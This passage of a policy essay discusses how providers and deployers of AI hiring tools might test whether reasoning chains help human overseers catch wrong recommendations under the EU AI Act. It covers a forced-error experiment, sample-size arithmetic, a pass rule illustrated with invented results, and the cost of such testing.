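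Checklists are easy to use, but an organisation can pass one without having effective oversight. It could tick an item such as "The system displays reasons for each recommendation" even if the reasoning chain only persuaded people to agree. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications that companies devise afterwards.

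Practitioners have similar worries. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight European specialists in law, compliance and AI for *From Regulation to Interaction*. The interviewees said that the field has no agreed definition of explainability and that the Act gives too little specific guidance. One feared that companies would adopt "superficial explanations just to meet regulations". Only eight of the 50 people approached took part, and seven of them worked in the private sector, so the interviews don't show how common such explanations will be.

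Several interviewees wanted companies to test their approach in regulatory sandboxes, where an authority supervises the testing. According to the European Parliament's timeline, each member state should have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027. That would leave four months before the high-risk rules start to apply to hiring tools.

The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that common assumptions about how people monitor automated decision-making are often too optimistic and can cause harm if accepted uncritically. This is a good reason to test oversight directly.

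AESIA suggests a method called "forced error". The provider builds a mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment, and the deployer uses it to see whether staff catch them. In the public aid example, the system might propose an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs. The official should notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range.

AESIA recommends this method for automation bias but sets no pass mark. The method alone can't show whether a reasoning chain helps, because it has no comparison group. The test also has to count how often staff reject correct recommendations.

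### A test for a hiring tool

A provider could adapt the forced-error method to test its chain as follows:

1. Experienced recruiters agree which applicants for a job deserve an interview, without seeing the tool's output. The provider selects recommendations that match their verdicts and others that conflict with them.
2. The wrong recommendations include misread CVs, missing considerations, and scores driven by something irrelevant such as the graduation year. A chain may expose some of these errors and hide others.
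3. The provider recruits overseers from its customers and randomly assigns them to see the recommendations with or without the chain. Everyone gets the same definition of the score and the same accuracy figures.
4. Each overseer accepts or rejects 40 recommendations at a normal working pace. Eight of them are wrong. The overseers also answer a few questions about what the score means.

Suppose overseers without the chain reject 50% of the wrong recommendations, and the provider wants to be able to detect a rise to 60%. The number of judgements of wrong recommendations that each group needs is

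*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385.

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the rise if it is real, at 80%.

The formula is valid only if the judgements are independent. But some people are more suspicious than others, so one person's eight answers tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.05, the provider has to multiply 385 by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.35. That gives about 520 judgements per group, which requires 65 overseers per group, or 130 in total. With a correlation of 0.2, each group would need 116 overseers.

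Even 130 is a minimum. If everyone saw the same eight wrong recommendations, the result might depend on peculiarities of those cases, so the provider should draw them from a larger pool. Doing so adds some variation that the formula does not include.

### What would count as a pass

The Act sets no pass mark, so the provider should choose a rule before seeing the results. A reasonable rule would require overseers who see the chain to reject significantly more wrong recommendations than those who don't, and to accept right ones at a rate no more than five percentage points lower. The invented results below show why both parts are necessary. The overall accuracy figures assume that 80% of recommendations are right, as in the test.

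| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | d′ | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the chain | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | 78.0% |
| With the chain: better judgement | 84% | 60% | 1.25 | 79.2% |
| With the chain: more caution | 75% | 60% | 0.93 | 72.0% |
| With the chain: more agreement | 90% | 40% | 1.03 | 80.0% |

Only the "better judgement" result satisfies the requirement. In the "more caution" row, the chain leads overseers to reject more wrong recommendations, but also many more right ones. In the "more agreement" row, overall accuracy is highest even though overseers catch fewer errors, so overall accuracy alone shouldn't be enough for a provider to pass.

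Even if a reasoning chain passed the test, the size of its benefit would still be uncertain. If the share of wrong recommendations that people rejected rose from 50% to 60% in a test of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would be about 3 to 17 percentage points.

A provider might argue that if its labels and instructions already enable overseers to interpret the score correctly, it may only have to show that the chain does no harm. Showing this could take a larger experiment. To rule out a fall of more than five points in the rejection of wrong recommendations, with the same power and correlation, the provider would need about 265 overseers in each group. A small test that found no significant difference wouldn't be enough, because it could easily miss a harmful effect.

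### What the test would miss

One in five recommendations in the test is wrong, but a good hiring tool might be wrong far less often. At an error rate of 2%, each overseer would have to judge 400 applications to see eight wrong recommendations, and the full test would need 52,000 judgements. So the provider has to test with frequent errors, even though people may read a chain less carefully when they rarely find a mistake.

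A single session also can't show the effect of habit. Overseers may study the chain while it is new and stop reading it after six months. The deployer could repeat the test later with the same staff, but the staff would know it was a test. Planting errors in everyday work would be more realistic, but AESIA advises against this because a planted error could lead to a real one.

AESIA also recommends recording the system's proposal and the person's final decision. A deployer could use these records to see whether overseers override the tool less often over time. A falling override rate might mean they have stopped checking, or the tool has improved. To find out which, someone would have to independently review a sample of the accepted recommendations.

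The test also depends on the experienced recruiters' verdicts. If the recruiters share the tool's prejudice against older applicants, the provider will count some discriminatory rejections as correct. More broadly, Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, which a system can't satisfy all at once. The provider should therefore also compare scores for CVs that differ only in details such as graduation year.

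### Does testing cost too much?

Langer and colleagues acknowledge that experiments require a lot of work and expertise in research with people. The results may not apply to other workplaces, and it is unclear how often companies should repeat the experiments after software updates or staff changes. Small businesses may be unable to afford the experiments.

The direct cost of the hiring test would be modest for a large provider. At three minutes per recommendation, each of the 130 overseers would spend two hours on it, for a total of 260 hours. If their time costs €50 an hour, the provider would spend €13,000, plus the cost of preparing the cases and analysing the results. It could use the findings for all customers who work in similar conditions, so they wouldn't each need their own experiment.

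Smaller providers could start with cheaper checks. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and running an experiment only where the answer remains unclear. Asking a dozen recruiters what the score means would reveal a badly labelled screen without a large trial. The Act's phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" also supports asking for less evidence where the risks are lower. A provider that can't afford to test a chain can leave it out, as long as overseers can interpret the output correctly without it.

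The cost objection is strongest for updates. A provider that builds on another company's language model may have to switch to a new version every few months, and the new model may write more persuasive reasons or leave out different things. Repeating the full test each time would be a heavy burden. Langer and colleagues suggest drawing on meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, but results so far vary so much between tasks that findings on exam questions can't replace a test with recruiters. A provider could run a smaller test after each update and repeat the full one if the smaller test suggests a problem, though the smaller test would detect only large changes in how recruiters respond.
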